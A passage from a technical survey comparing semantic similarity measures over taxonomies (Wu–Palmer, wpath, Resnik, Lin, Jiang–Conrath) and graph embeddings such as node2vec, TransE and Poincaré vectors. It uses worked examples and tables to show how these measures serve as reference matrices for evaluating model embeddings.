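Two studies that report using Wu–Palmer may have used different formulas. Wu and Palmer defined N<sub>1</sub>, N<sub>2</sub> and N<sub>3</sub> as numbers of nodes on a path, but did not say whether the end nodes count. The depth formula above corresponds to counting edges for N<sub>1</sub> and N<sub>2</sub> and nodes for N<sub>3</sub>. *Ontology-Based Quality Evaluation of Value Generalization Hierarchies for Data Anonymization* (2015) counts links throughout, and gives a similarity of 0.8 for "car" and "compact car" in a small hierarchy where "car" is two links below the root. Giving the root a depth of 1 instead of 0 would change this to 0.86. Zhu, Li and colleagues also count links.

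| How the lengths are counted | dog–cat | chair–car | dog–owl | animal–artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth in nodes (root = 1) | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Depth in edges (root = 0) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| All nodes, including both ends of each path | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Whether the root has depth 0 or 1 affects ranks as well as values. Chair–car is closer than dog–owl when the root has depth 1, but the two pairs tie when it has depth 0. Using depth 0 instead of 1 raises the Spearman correlation with the example embeddings from 0.84 to 0.87, a larger change than switching from path length to Wu–Palmer made. The example has only ten pairs, so it shows that the effect is possible but not that it is large in practice.

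When the root has depth 0, any two concepts whose only shared ancestor is the root have a similarity of 0, however far apart they are. In Zhu, Li and colleagues' results, "journey" and "car" score 0, as do "rooster" and "voyage". When the root has depth 1, such pairs have small positive similarities that depend on the depths of the two concepts. The choice of root depth could affect a large share of the similarity matrix if the list of concepts is very mixed.

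The choice of root depth matters more when the root is artificial. *Dense Embeddings Preserving the Semantic Relationships in WordNet* (2020) places an artificial root above the verbs, and *Disambiguating Noun Groupings with Respect to WordNet Senses* did the same for the nouns. Two verbs directly below such a root have a Wu–Palmer similarity of 2/4 = 0.50 if the root has depth 1, twice that of the dog and the chair. Their similarity is 0 if the root has depth 0, which seems more sensible for two unconnected verbs.

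Adding an artificial root above a hierarchy that already has one also changes the scores, because it adds 1 to every depth. In the example, dog–cat rises from 0.80 to 0.83 and each animal–artefact pair from 0.25 to 0.40. Each further level at the top reduces the relative differences between the pairs' sums of depths, so their ranking gets closer to the ranking by plain path length.

Concepts with several parents can have more than one depth, and two such concepts can have several lowest common subsumers. McInnes and Pedersen use the deepest subsumer. *Dense Embeddings Preserving the Semantic Relationships in WordNet* does too, and defines a concept's depth by its shortest route to the root. Together, these two rules can give different concepts a similarity of 1 or more. Suppose the example taxonomy has a node "pet" directly under organism, and dog and cat are children of both pet and mammal.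 The shortest routes from the root to dog and cat now pass through pet, so both have depth 4. Their deepest common subsumer is still mammal, also at depth 4, so the depth formula gives 8/(4 + 4) = 1, as if dog and cat were the same concept. If "pet" were directly under entity, their similarity would be 8/6, which is greater than 1.

The original formula avoids this because it measures N<sub>1</sub> and N<sub>2</sub> from the chosen subsumer, not the root. It still gives 8/10 = 0.80 with mammal as the subsumer, and it gives 6/8 = 0.75 with pet under organism. The two forms of Wu–Palmer agree in a tree but can differ in a graph with multiple parents, so a study that keeps WordNet's multiple parents should report which form it used, where the depth count starts, and how it picked the subsumer. A quick check is to look for pairs of different concepts with a similarity of 1 or more.

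### Weighting the path by information content

Zhu and Iglesias (2017), in *Computing Semantic Similarity of Concepts in Knowledge Graphs*, proposed a measure called wpath that keeps the path length but replaces depth with another indicator of specificity, the information content (IC) of the subsumer. Information content is minus the logarithm of the probability of meeting a concept or anything below it, so it is 0 for the root and high for rare, specific concepts. The formula is

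$$\mathrm{sim}_{wpath}(a,b)=\frac{1}{1+d(a,b)\,k^{\,IC(s)}},$$

where k is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. If k is 1, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + d). With a smaller k, a path counts as shorter the more specific its subsumer is.

In the example corpus, 70 of the 200 words refer to mammals and 128 to artefacts, so mammal has an information content of 1.05 and artefact 0.45 (with natural logarithms). With k = 0.8, the two-edge path between dog and cat counts as 1.58 edges, and the two-edge path between chair and car as 1.81. The path from dog to owl counts as 3.18, while a path through the root keeps its full length of 6. The resulting similarities are 0.39, 0.36, 0.24 and 0.14, which rank the pairs in the same order as Wu–Palmer.

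Wu–Palmer puts dog and cat closer together than chair and car because mammal is deeper than artefact, whereas wpath does so because mammals appear less often in the corpus than artefacts. If "car" occurred 10 times instead of 100, artefacts would be rarer than mammals, and wpath would put chair and car closer together than dog and cat.

The weighting can be strong in large taxonomies. With k = 0.8, an eight-edge path counts as about one edge if its subsumer has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

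Replacing depth makes the similarity less dependent on editors' decisions. Inserting "vertebrate" above mammal does not change the dog–cat similarity, because the counts below mammal stay the same. But inserting "canine" and "feline" below it still doubles the path, and the similarity falls from 0.39 to 0.24. The formula applies one weight to the whole path, so it cannot correct for extra detail between the concepts and their subsumer.

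Zhu and Iglesias designed wpath for WordNet and for knowledge graphs such as DBpedia, which draws its facts from Wikipedia. Marking every mention of a concept in a corpus is expensive, so they also proposed counting the concept's instances in the graph. The documentation of Sematch, a software package that Zhu maintains, gives similarities for two pairs of classes from the knowledge graph YAGO. Dancer–actor and dancer–singer score 0.64 and 0.54 with corpus counts, and 0.42 and 0.33 with graph counts. Graph counts lower both similarities here but keep the pairs in the same order.

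Zhu and Iglesias compared wpath with human ratings on standard sets of word pairs and reported a statistically significant improvement over other measures. According to Chandrasekaran and Mago, the version with corpus counts did better on most of these sets. Sematch includes Steiger's Z test, which suits this comparison because it checks whether two measures differ in their correlation with the same ratings.

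The other test was to classify nouns such as "pasta", "steak" and "tea" into categories such as food and drinks by their similarity to known examples, and wpath had the best accuracy of the measures they tried. This evidence is useful because it does not rely on ratings of isolated word pairs. But assigning steak to food mostly requires getting broad categories right, while a reference matrix also has to rank pairs within those categories.

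*Recent Advances in Ontology-based Semantic Similarity Measures and Information Content Models* concludes that only a few recent hybrid measures based on information content have a significantly higher Spearman correlation with human ratings than path-based measures.

The main practical difficulty with wpath is choosing k, which Chandrasekaran and Mago note needs tuning for each knowledge graph and domain. Tuning k on human similarity ratings lets those ratings influence the reference matrix, so the matrix is no longer an independent standard for judging whether a model's concepts are human-like. Tuning it on the model's embeddings would be worse, because the matrix would favour the model under test. It is safer to fix k in advance, or to report results for several values including k = 1, which shows how much of the result comes from path length alone.

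wpath also doesn't help when all the concepts on a list share one parent. In Wikidata, every pair of people connected through the hub "human" has the same path length and the same subsumer, so wpath gives all these pairs the same similarity, whatever the value of k.

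## Information-content measures: Resnik, Lin and Jiang–Conrath

Path length and Wu–Palmer both depend on how many levels the editors put between two concepts. Resnik, Lin and Jiang–Conrath, three measures from the 1990s, avoid this by using the links only to find shared ancestors and calculating distances from word counts. All three use information content (IC), which wpath uses as a weight.

### Passing counts up the taxonomy

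As a formula, the information content of a concept c is

$$IC(c)=-\ln p(c),$$

where p(c) is the probability of meeting c or anything below it. To estimate p(c), Resnik counted each occurrence of a noun towards its own concept and every concept above it, so that "dime" also counts as a coin and as cash, and then divided by the total number of nouns. If several routes lead from a concept to the same ancestor, the ancestor still receives the count only once.

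In the example, 40 dogs and 30 cats give mammal a count of 70, and the two owls bring animal to 72.

| Concept | Count | p | IC |
|---|---|---|---|
| entity | 200 | 1.00 | 0 |
| artefact | 128 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| car | 100 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| organism, animal | 72 | 0.36 | 1.02 |
| mammal | 70 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| dog | 40 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| cat | 30 | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| chair | 28 | 0.14 | 1.97 |
| bird, owl | 2 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

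A parent's count is never smaller than its child's, so a concept's IC is never lower than its parent's. Organism and animal have the same IC because this taxonomy contains no organisms other than animals.

### The three formulas

Let s be the shared ancestor of a and b with the highest information content, which in a tree is the lowest common subsumer. The measures are

$$\mathrm{sim}_{R}(a,b)=IC(s),\qquad \mathrm{sim}_{L}(a,b)=\frac{2\,IC(s)}{IC(a)+IC(b)},$$

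$$d_{JC}(a,b)=IC(a)+IC(b)-2\,IC(s).$$

The first measure, Resnik's, is based on the idea that two concepts are similar to the extent that they share information, and that their most informative shared ancestor carries that information. A nickel and a dime, for example, are both coins, whereas a nickel and a credit card share only the broader category "medium of exchange".

Resnik's measure ignores everything below s. Budanitsky and Hirst (2006), in *Evaluating WordNet-based Measures of Lexical Semantic Relatedness*, note that "money" and "credit" get the same score as "dime" and "credit card", because both pairs meet at "medium of exchange". A concept's similarity to itself is its own IC, so in the example a car is less similar to itself (0.69) than a dog is to a cat (1.05). Resnik defended this property by citing evidence that people find identical complex objects, such as twins, more alike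 than identical simple shapes.

Lin (1998), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition of Similarity*, derived the second formula from assumptions about similarity in general. These assumptions imply that similarity is the information needed to state what two things have in common, divided by the information needed to describe both fully. Describing a dog and a cat takes IC(dog) + IC(cat). Stating what they share means saying that each is a mammal, which takes 2 IC(mammal). The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is 1 when a concept is compared with itself, except for the root, where the formula gives 0/0.

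Jiang and Conrath started from path length and gave each edge its own length. The edge from a parent to a child has length −ln p(child | parent), which equals IC(child) − IC(parent). An edge is therefore short if most occurrences of the parent are occurrences of that child. Adding the edge lengths along the path between two concepts gives the third formula. Their full version also weighted edges by depth, density and link type, but later work mostly uses the version without these weights.

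| Pair | Path length | Resnik similarity | Lin similarity | Jiang–Conrath distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 2 | 1.05 | 0.60 | 1.41 |
| chair–car | 2 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 1.77 |
| dog–owl | 4 | 1.02 | 0.33 | 4.17 |
| cat–owl | 4 | 1.02 | 0.31 | 4.46 |
| dog–car | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |
| cat–car | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.59 |
| dog–chair | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3.58 |
| cat–chair | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3.86 |
| owl–car | 6 | 0 | 0 | 5.30 |
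| owl–chair | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6.57 |

Under Jiang–Conrath, the dog is nearer to the car than to the owl because owls are rare in this corpus. Only 2 of the 72 animals are birds, so the edge from animal to bird alone has a length of 3.58. If the corpus had 30 owls, the dog–owl distance would be 2.12 and the dog–car distance 2.56. Under both Resnik and Lin, the dog is closer to the owl than to the car.

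The Spearman correlation with the example embeddings is 0.88 for Resnik, 0.85 for Lin and 0.31 for Jiang–Conrath, compared with 0.83 for path length. The invented counts exaggerate the gap, but they show that information-content measures can differ more from each other than from path length.

All three measures solve the problem of extra levels. Inserting "canine" and "feline" below "mammal" leaves the last three columns unchanged, because the new nodes do not change the counts of dogs, cats or mammals.

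### Depth and information content in one scheme

The formulas for Lin and Jiang–Conrath have the same form as those for Wu–Palmer and path length, respectively. We write f(c) for the specificity of a concept c, measured by either its depth or its information content.

| Way of combining | f = depth | f = information content |
|---|---|---|
| f(a) + f(b) − 2f(s) | path length | Jiang–Conrath |
| 2f(s) / (f(a) + f(b)) | Wu–Palmer | Lin |

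The two columns coincide in a regular taxonomy, where every concept has m equally frequent children. Each step down divides the probability by m, so a concept's information content is ln m times its number of edges from the root. The Jiang–Conrath distance is then ln m times the path length, and Lin's similarity equals Wu–Palmer with the root at depth 0. Lin had shown that Wu–Palmer is a special case of this similarity, which is why Budanitsky and Hirst left it out of their comparison.

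Information content has an advantage over depth in a graph where concepts can have multiple parents. Harispe and colleagues require that a specificity function never increase from a concept to its ancestors, and they note that minimal depth can break this rule. Information content always satisfies it, so Lin's similarity cannot exceed 1, whereas the depth form of Wu–Palmer can.

The choice between subtracting and dividing matters most for pairs that meet only at the root, where f(s) is 0. Dividing gives all these pairs a similarity of 0. Lin adopted this as an explicit assumption, arguing that "depth-first search" and "leather sofa" are no more and no less similar than "rectangle" and "interest rate". Subtracting leaves a distance of f(a) + f(b), so unrelated pairs still differ. Lin's measure therefore produces many ties in the reference matrix, while Jiang–Conrath produces few but orders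 the unrelated pairs entirely by how common the two concepts are.

### Word frequency in the reference matrix

To see how much of the Jiang–Conrath matrix comes from word frequency alone, drop the last term of the formula and give every pair the distance IC(a) + IC(b). For the five concepts at the ends of the branches, this requires only the word counts, so the resulting table contains no taxonomy at all. Its Spearman correlations with the four measures are:

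| Measure | Correlation with the frequency-only table |
|---|---|
| Jiang–Conrath distance | 0.85 |
| Path length | 0.00 |
| Lin dissimilarity | 0.00 |
| Resnik dissimilarity | −0.16 |

The exact zeros are specific to this example. Lin still depends on frequency because it divides by the information content of both concepts, and Resnik does because it uses how common their shared category is. But neither uses frequency to rank pairs whose only shared category is the root, and these pairs make up much of the matrix for a mixed list of concepts.

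Embeddings also reflect word frequency. Yang and Yin concluded from their comparison with human ratings that neural embeddings may be biased by variations in word usage, whereas path length is not. *Distributional Measures as Proxies for Semantic Relatedness* (Mohammad and Hirst, 2012) describes a related problem with pointwise mutual information, which was used in an older way of building word vectors from text. It measures how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts, and it scores rare words too high. One correction multiplies the score by n/(n + 1), where n is the count of the rarer word. This halves the score if the rarer word occurs only once and barely changes it if both words are common.

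A model that places rare words far from everything else would therefore correlate with a Jiang–Conrath matrix even if it had not learned that an owl is an animal. Comparing the embeddings with the frequency-only table quickly checks for this, and a partial correlation can then remove the shared effect of frequency.

The influence of frequency is sometimes useful. Resnik regarded the corpus as a way to adapt a fixed taxonomy to different contexts. For instance, counts from medical articles would make diseases less informative and furniture more so. Whether this is desirable depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model organises concepts as people do, some influence of frequency may belong in the standard, since people's sense of similarity may depend on how typical an example is. Frequency should not affect the standard for testing whether a model captures which things are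 kinds of which.

The same problem arises when the counts come from a database instead of a text. Researchers often compute information content from the number of genes linked to each concept in the Gene Ontology, a knowledge base of what genes do. Harispe and colleagues warn that biologists have studied some genes, such as those related to drugs, more than others. A function may therefore look common only because its genes have been studied more.

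### Unseen concepts and ambiguous words

A concept that never occurs in the corpus has a probability of 0 and infinite information content. If the example taxonomy also had a kiwi under bird, but "kiwi" did not occur in the corpus, the kiwi would have an infinite Jiang–Conrath distance and a Lin similarity of 0 to both the owl and the chair.

The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every count, but distances for unseen concepts then depend mostly on the constant chosen. Adding 1 to the count of each leaf concept gives a kiwi–owl distance of 1.67, whereas adding 0.1 gives 3.14. The dog–cat distance is 1.41 in both cases.

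Many concepts never occur in a small corpus. Jiang and Conrath took their counts from SemCor, a part of the Brown Corpus in which annotators had marked the WordNet sense of each word. Only slightly over 25% of WordNet's noun senses occurred in it, so they used a more elaborate smoothing method, Good–Turing estimation. Missing counts should be less of a problem for frequent words, which researchers often choose for comparisons with embeddings.

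Converting the distance into a similarity can also produce infinite values. NLTK, a popular Python library for language processing, reports Jiang–Conrath similarity as 1/d, which is infinite when d is 0. This happens for synonyms, because they share a node. Different concepts can also have a distance of 0, as bird and owl do in the example because every bird in the corpus is an owl. NLTK returns 10<sup>300</sup> in place of infinity. One such entry makes a Pearson correlation or CKA meaningless, but in a rank correlation the pair just ranks as the closest. Using the distance itself avoids the problem.

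Larger corpora usually have no sense annotations. Resnik used the whole Brown Corpus, about a million words, and counted each noun towards all its senses, so every "crane" counted as both a bird and a machine. Suppose the example corpus had 20 more words, all of them "crane", with 19 meaning the machine and one the bird. Correct counts would give bird an information content of 4.29. Resnik's method gives 2.30, as if birds were seven times as common. Jiang and Conrath describe an alternative that divides each count equally among the word's senses. It gives 2.91, which is still far off because the senses are not equally common.

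Budanitsky and Hirst also chose the full, untagged corpus, accepting less accurate counts to get more data. Another drawback for a comparison with embeddings is that the measure and the embedding share even more frequency information, because a rare sense inherits the frequency of the whole word and a model's starting embedding also covers the whole word.

Comparing two words by their most similar pair of senses can also mislead. Resnik's measure gave "tobacco" and "horse" a similarity of 8.26, higher than the 7.63 for "tobacco" and "alcohol", because "horse" is slang for heroin, so "tobacco" and "horse" can both name a narcotic.

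### Information content from the shape of the taxonomy

Intrinsic information content avoids these problems by replacing the corpus with the taxonomy itself. Seco's version assumes that a concept is more general the more concepts lie below it. Zhou's version adds depth:

$$IC(c)=k\left(1-\frac{\ln |D(c)|}{\ln N}\right)+(1-k)\,\frac{\ln \mathrm{depth}(c)}{\ln \mathrm{depth}_{\max}}.$$

Here D(c) is the set containing c and everything below it, N is the number of concepts in the taxonomy, and k is a weight that Zhou set to 0.6. Setting k to 1 gives Seco's version. Sánchez's version compares the number of end concepts below c with the number of its ancestors, to distinguish concepts that have the same number of descendants but differ in how concrete they are.

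The example has 11 concepts, three of which are mammal and its descendants, so Seco's formula gives mammal an information content of 1 − ln 3/ln 11 = 0.54. Each concept at the end of a branch gets 1. Jiang–Conrath distances are then 0.92 for dog–cat and chair–car, 1.49 for dog–owl and 2 for every animal–artefact pair. The owl is no longer an outlier, and the pairs rank as they do under path length, with the same ties. Like Wu–Palmer, Zhou's version breaks the tie between the two closest pairs, with distances of 0.66 for dog–cat and 0.75 for chair–car.

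With Seco's version, the choice between Resnik, Lin and Jiang–Conrath doesn't affect an RSA score based on rank correlation if every concept on the researcher's list is at the end of a branch. IC(a) and IC(b) are then both 1, so the three formulas reduce to IC(s), IC(s) and 2 − 2 IC(s), which rank all pairs identically. The same is true of Sánchez's version, which also gives all end concepts the same value. The three measures differ if the list includes concepts from higher levels, or if the information content comes from a corpus.

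The drawback is that the editors' decisions affect the distances again. Inserting "canine" and "feline" raises the dog–cat distance under Seco's formula from 0.92 to 1.25 and lowers the chair–car distance to 0.86. Harispe and colleagues caution that intrinsic measures assume a taxonomy that covers its subject evenly. WordNet's coverage is uneven, so a category with hundreds of listed plant species looks very general even if people rarely talk about any of them.

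Intrinsic information content seems the better default for testing whether a model has learned a taxonomy, because its errors come from the taxonomy and are unlikely to match a frequency effect in the embeddings. Corpus counts are more useful in a second version of the measure. If a result appears only with corpus counts, word frequency is the first explanation to check.

### Early tests against human ratings

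Most of the early evidence comes from one list of 30 noun pairs. In 1991, Miller and Charles asked 38 students to rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 4. They had chosen ten pairs each of high, intermediate and low similarity from an older list of 65 by Rubenstein and Goodenough. The table gives absolute Pearson correlations with the average ratings.

| Test | Pairs | Path length | Leacock–Chodorow | Resnik | Lin | Jiang–Conrath |
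|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resnik, first test | 28 | 0.66 | – | 0.79 | – | – |
| Resnik, follow-up | 100 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.69 | – | – |
| Jiang and Conrath | 30 | 0.60 | – | 0.79 | – | 0.83 |
| Lin | 28 | – | – | 0.79 | 0.83 | – |
| Budanitsky and Hirst | 30 | – | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Budanitsky and Hirst | 65 | – | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Two of the tests have only 28 pairs because WordNet did not yet contain "woodland". Resnik gave the list to ten new raters, whose individual ratings correlated with the original averages at 0.90 on average over the 28 pairs. That correlation is a rough ceiling for any measure.

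Much of information content's lead over path length in Resnik's first test came from how he handled pairs of nouns with no common ancestor. His version of WordNet had several separate noun hierarchies, and he gave pairs from different hierarchies a similarity of 0. A longer account, *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (Resnik, 2011), reports that joining the hierarchies under an artificial root raised path length's score from 0.66 to 0.78.

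Resnik also tried 1 − p(s) in place of −log p(s), and the correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.67. As with path length and Leacock–Chodorow, the two measures differ only by the logarithm, so a rank correlation would be the same for both.

Jiang and Conrath's 0.83 is the best result from several settings of their depth and density weights, all tried on the same 30 pairs. Their plain formula scored 0.81, slightly above Resnik's 0.79. Removing one pair, furnace and stove, raised their best result to 0.87, a bigger change than the difference between the plain formula and Resnik's measure. In Lin's test, Wu–Palmer scored 0.80, so replacing depth with information content raised the score by about 0.03.

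The ranking of the measures also changes with the word pairs used. In Budanitsky and Hirst's results, Jiang–Conrath is the best of these four measures on a list of 30 word pairs and almost the worst on a list of 65 that includes those 30.

Changing the software can have an even larger effect. *Roget's Thesaurus and Semantic Similarity* (Jarmasz and Szpakowicz, 2012) reports a correlation of only 0.70 for Jiang–Conrath on the 30 pairs, using a publicly available package. The scores it lists look like 1/(1 + d) rather than the distances d. Converting them back to distances gives a correlation of about 0.86, so the low figure seems to come from the original conversion to 1/(1 + d), not the measure.

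About 30 pairs are too few to establish differences this small. With 30 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.62 to 0.90, which covers nearly every result in the table. Testing two measures on the same pairs reduces the uncertainty about their difference, but many researchers have used this list, and some have tuned their formulas on it. Mohammad and Hirst cite the shortage of human ratings as a limitation of this method of evaluation.

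On the larger WordSim-353 list, Jarmasz and Szpakowicz found that the best WordNet measure, Resnik's, reached a correlation of only 0.375, but the list mixes similarity with relatedness.

The taxonomy may matter more than the formula. In *A Comparison of WordNet and Roget's Taxonomy for Measuring Semantic Similarity*, Mc Hale applied plain edge counting to Roget's thesaurus and obtained a correlation of 0.88. Jarmasz and Szpakowicz obtained the same correlation on the 30 pairs with a different edition of Roget's, which they chose partly because its hierarchy is very regular. Both results are higher than any in the table, which suggests that information content helps largely by compensating for WordNet's uneven edges.

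Jiang–Conrath has better support from applications. Yang and Yin cite three studies in which it outperformed most of the measures tested. The tasks were finding a word's main sense, choosing senses in context and detecting misused words. But these tasks mainly require finding the closest concepts, so the results give little evidence of how well the measure orders distant pairs.

Resnik's follow-up is probably the most relevant test for reference matrices. He randomly paired frequent nouns from online newsgroups, so most of the 100 pairs were dissimilar, as they are when a researcher compares every concept on a list with every other. Path length did badly because it made many unrelated pairs look too similar. Information content had its largest lead here, 0.69 against 0.41. The study did not include Lin or Jiang–Conrath, which differ most from each other on such distant pairs.

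## Graph embeddings as the source of distances

A graph embedding gives every node in a knowledge base a vector learned only from the graph's edges. The distance between two concepts is then the distance between their vectors, as it is for a model's embeddings. Christiansen and colleagues used such vectors for Wikidata.

Graph embedding distances are learned rather than computed from a fixed formula, as path length and the information-content measures are, so what closeness between two nodes means depends on the training objective. Some methods train the embeddings to reflect shared neighbourhoods, some to distinguish true facts from false ones, and one to match a measure chosen in advance.

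### Random walks

DeepWalk and node2vec adapt word2vec, which learns word vectors from text by predicting which words occur near each other. *Walk Extraction Strategies for Node Embeddings with RDF2Vec in Knowledge Graphs* (2020) describes them as among the first methods to extend such techniques to graphs. Both methods generate random walks, each of which starts at a node and repeatedly moves to a random neighbour. They then train on the resulting sequences of nodes as if they were sentences. DeepWalk chooses among the neighbours with equal probability, while node2vec lets the user adjust the probabilities.

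Zhong and Rajapakse (2020), in *Graph embeddings on gene ontology annotations for protein–protein interaction prediction*, set out node2vec's objective. If f(n) is the vector of node n, the model's probability of meeting node n′ near n is

$$P(n'\mid n)=\frac{\exp\big(f(n')\cdot f(n)\big)}{\sum_{m}\exp\big(f(m)\cdot f(n)\big)}.$$

Training adjusts the vectors to maximize the probability of the nodes that occurred near n on the walks. Two nodes with the same surroundings therefore get similar vectors, even if no edge joins them.

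In the example taxonomy, a walk from dog or cat has to go to mammal, and from there to animal, dog or cat with equal probability. Training should therefore give dog and cat the same vector, apart from random variation. The same applies to chair and car, whose only neighbour is artefact. Path length, by contrast, puts each pair at a distance of 2. In WordNet's plant section, hundreds of species under one parent could end up at almost the same point if they have no other links.

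DeepWalk and node2vec ignore edge labels. RDF2Vec, a related method, works on directed graphs with labelled edges, so it is a more natural fit for a knowledge graph.

### Models trained to score facts

Another family of methods treats the knowledge graph as a list of triples, such as (France, has capital, Paris), and learns vectors that give true triples higher scores than false ones. The usual purpose is link prediction, or finding facts missing from the graph.

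TransE represents each relation as a vector too, and tries to make the subject's vector plus the relation's vector equal the object's vector. In a set of lecture slides, Paulheim (2023) describes the training as minimising the sum of

$$\lVert s+r-o\rVert$$

over all triples in the graph, while trying to keep the error smaller for these than for triples that are not in it.

Suppose France has the vector (1, 1), Germany (2, 1) and the relation "has capital" (3, 4). A perfect fit then puts Paris at (4, 5) and Berlin at (5, 5). Paris is at a distance of 5 from France, even though an edge joins them, but only 1 from Berlin, with which it shares no edge. In general, the distance between two entities joined by a relation should equal the length of that relation's vector, and the objective doesn't require the vector to be short. Relations that hold in both directions are an exception. If France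 plus "shares a border with" equals Germany, and Germany plus the same vector equals France, the relation's vector must be zero and the two countries must have the same vector.

A taxonomy has only one relation, so every edge has the same vector r. If the embedding fits perfectly, dog and cat must be at the same point because both lead to mammal by r. Mammal and bird must also share a point because both lead to animal, so owl is at the same point as dog and cat. A concept's position then depends only on its depth, and the distance between two concepts is the length of r times the difference between their depths. Dog, cat and owl are four edges below entity (through organism, animal, and mammal or bird), while chair and car are only two below it. Adding two levels between artefact and its children would put all five at one point.

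Training against false triples counteracts this collapse, because in a collapsed space "an owl is a kind of mammal" fits as well as "an owl is a kind of bird". The vectors are a compromise between the two effects, so their distances are hard to predict from the graph.

TransR projects entities into a different space for each relation. Kutuzov and colleagues explain that the same two entities can therefore be close for one relation and far apart for another. A reference matrix needs one distance per pair, so the researcher has to choose whether to compute distances from the vectors before projection or in the space of one relation.

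Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, class ComplEx as a factorisation method. Its vectors h, r and t, for the subject, relation and object, consist of complex numbers, and the score of a triple is

$$\varphi(h,r,t)=\mathrm{Re}\Big(\sum_k h_k\,r_k\,\bar t_k\Big).$$

Linked entities need not be close under ComplEx either, because when a relation has a negative value in some coordinate, entities with opposite values there score higher. Ordinary cosine similarity doesn't apply directly to complex numbers, but one workaround is to treat the real and imaginary parts as separate coordinates.

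BigGraph is software from Facebook for training such models on very large graphs. It splits the graph into parts so that the whole graph does not have to fit in memory. It supports several scoring rules, including those of TransE and ComplEx, so a study that takes its distances from BigGraph should also report which rule it used.

In *Do Similar Entities have Similar Embeddings?*, Hubert, Paulheim and colleagues (2023) tested whether these models place similar entities together. They compared each entity's nearest neighbours by cosine with its nearest neighbours in the graph, where they measured similarity as the share of statements two entities have in common. In their example, Bob and Julie both play the guitar but live in different cities and have different friends. They share one of five distinct statements, so their similarity is 0.2. Including statements two steps away raises the similarity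 to 0.5, because the cities are in the same country and region, and Bob and Julie each have a friend who works for Vodafone.

Hubert and colleagues tested seven link-prediction models and RDF2Vec, and found only a limited match between similarity in the embeddings and similarity measured by counting shared statements in the graph. The match varied between classes of entity, and in most cases better link prediction did not come with a closer match. The models also relied on different relations. Counting shared statements is only one possible way to measure similarity, so the mismatch does not make the embeddings wrong. But two embeddings of the same graph can reflect different ideas of similarity, and a good link-prediction score is no reason to trust the distances.

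### Hyperbolic distance

Poincaré embeddings change the geometry. They place every node inside a ball of radius 1 and measure the distance between two points u and v as

$$d(u,v)=\operatorname{arcosh}\left(1+\frac{2\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert^2)}\right).$$

The denominator shrinks towards the edge of the ball, so small gaps there correspond to long distances. The distance from the centre to a point 0.8 of the way out is 2.20, while the distance from 0.90 to 0.99 along the same radius is 2.35. Using Euclidean distance on these coordinates would therefore give badly wrong results.

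This geometry suits trees for two reasons. First, the number of nodes in a tree can multiply with every level, and the room in hyperbolic space also grows exponentially with distance from the centre. Second, the path between two branches of a tree has to pass through a common ancestor, and the hyperbolic distance between points far from the centre in different directions is similarly close to the length of the route through the centre. For two points 0.99 from the centre in perpendicular directions, the hyperbolic distance is 9.89, or 93% of the length of that route, compared with 71% in ordinary geometry.

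*Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (Moreira, Marinho and colleagues, 2026) tests how well several kinds of embedding reconstruct WordNet. For nouns, Poincaré vectors with 10 coordinates reached a mean average precision of 86.5%, and ordinary vectors with 128 coordinates reached 95.1%. The Lorentz model reached 92.8% with 10 coordinates. It describes the same hyperbolic space as the Poincaré model in a different coordinate system, so the gap between the two presumably comes from the optimisation.

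Hyperbolic vectors are compact but not always more accurate. With 5 coordinates each, Poincaré vectors had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings of the degree to which one noun is a kind of another, compared with 0.39 for ordinary vectors. In a separate task, vectors with 10 coordinates each were used to predict links to ancestors that were missing from the training data. Poincaré vectors had a higher F1 score than ordinary vectors (85.4 against 78.1) when training included half of the indirect links, but a lower one (71.5 against 75.4) when it included a tenth.

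The reconstruction test is also too weak to validate a reference matrix. It counts a concept as linked to all its ancestors, so dog–mammal and dog–entity are both correct links. An embedding can therefore pass without placing dog closer to mammal than to entity, or closer to cat than to owl. Moreira and colleagues also warn that hyperbolic embeddings may struggle with non-hierarchical relations, which would be a drawback for most of Wikidata.

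### Training vectors to reproduce a measure

With the methods so far, distances are a by-product. Kutuzov and colleagues designed path2vec to reproduce a measure of the researcher's choice. The researcher first calculates the similarity s<sub>ij</sub> of many pairs of nodes, and training then looks for vectors whose dot products match these values. The loss for a batch B of pairs is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(i,j)\in B}\Big[(v_i\cdot v_j-s_{ij})^2-\alpha\,(v_i\cdot v_n+v_j\cdot v_m)\Big].$$

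The squared term penalises any gap between the dot product and the target. The other term pulls adjacent nodes together, since n is a neighbour of i and m is a neighbour of j. Its weight α was only 0.01 in the experiments.

WordNet's 82,115 noun synsets form about 3.4 billion pairs. Kutuzov and colleagues dropped pairs with low similarity and kept at most 50 partners for each synset, which left about 4 million pairs for path length, or 0.12% of the total. They then added random pairs with a target similarity of 0. The pruning improved their results, but it left almost no information in training about which of two distant pairs is closer.

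The table compares path2vec with four other embeddings on 666 rated noun pairs from the SimLex-999 list. It gives Spearman correlations with the original WordNet measures, not with the ratings. DeepWalk, node2vec and TransR learned only from "is a kind of" edges. FSE, an earlier method, turns each synset into a string of 128 binary digits.

| Embedding | Path length | Leacock–Chodorow | Wu–Palmer | Jiang–Conrath |
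|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransR | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| node2vec | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| DeepWalk | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| FSE | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| path2vec | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

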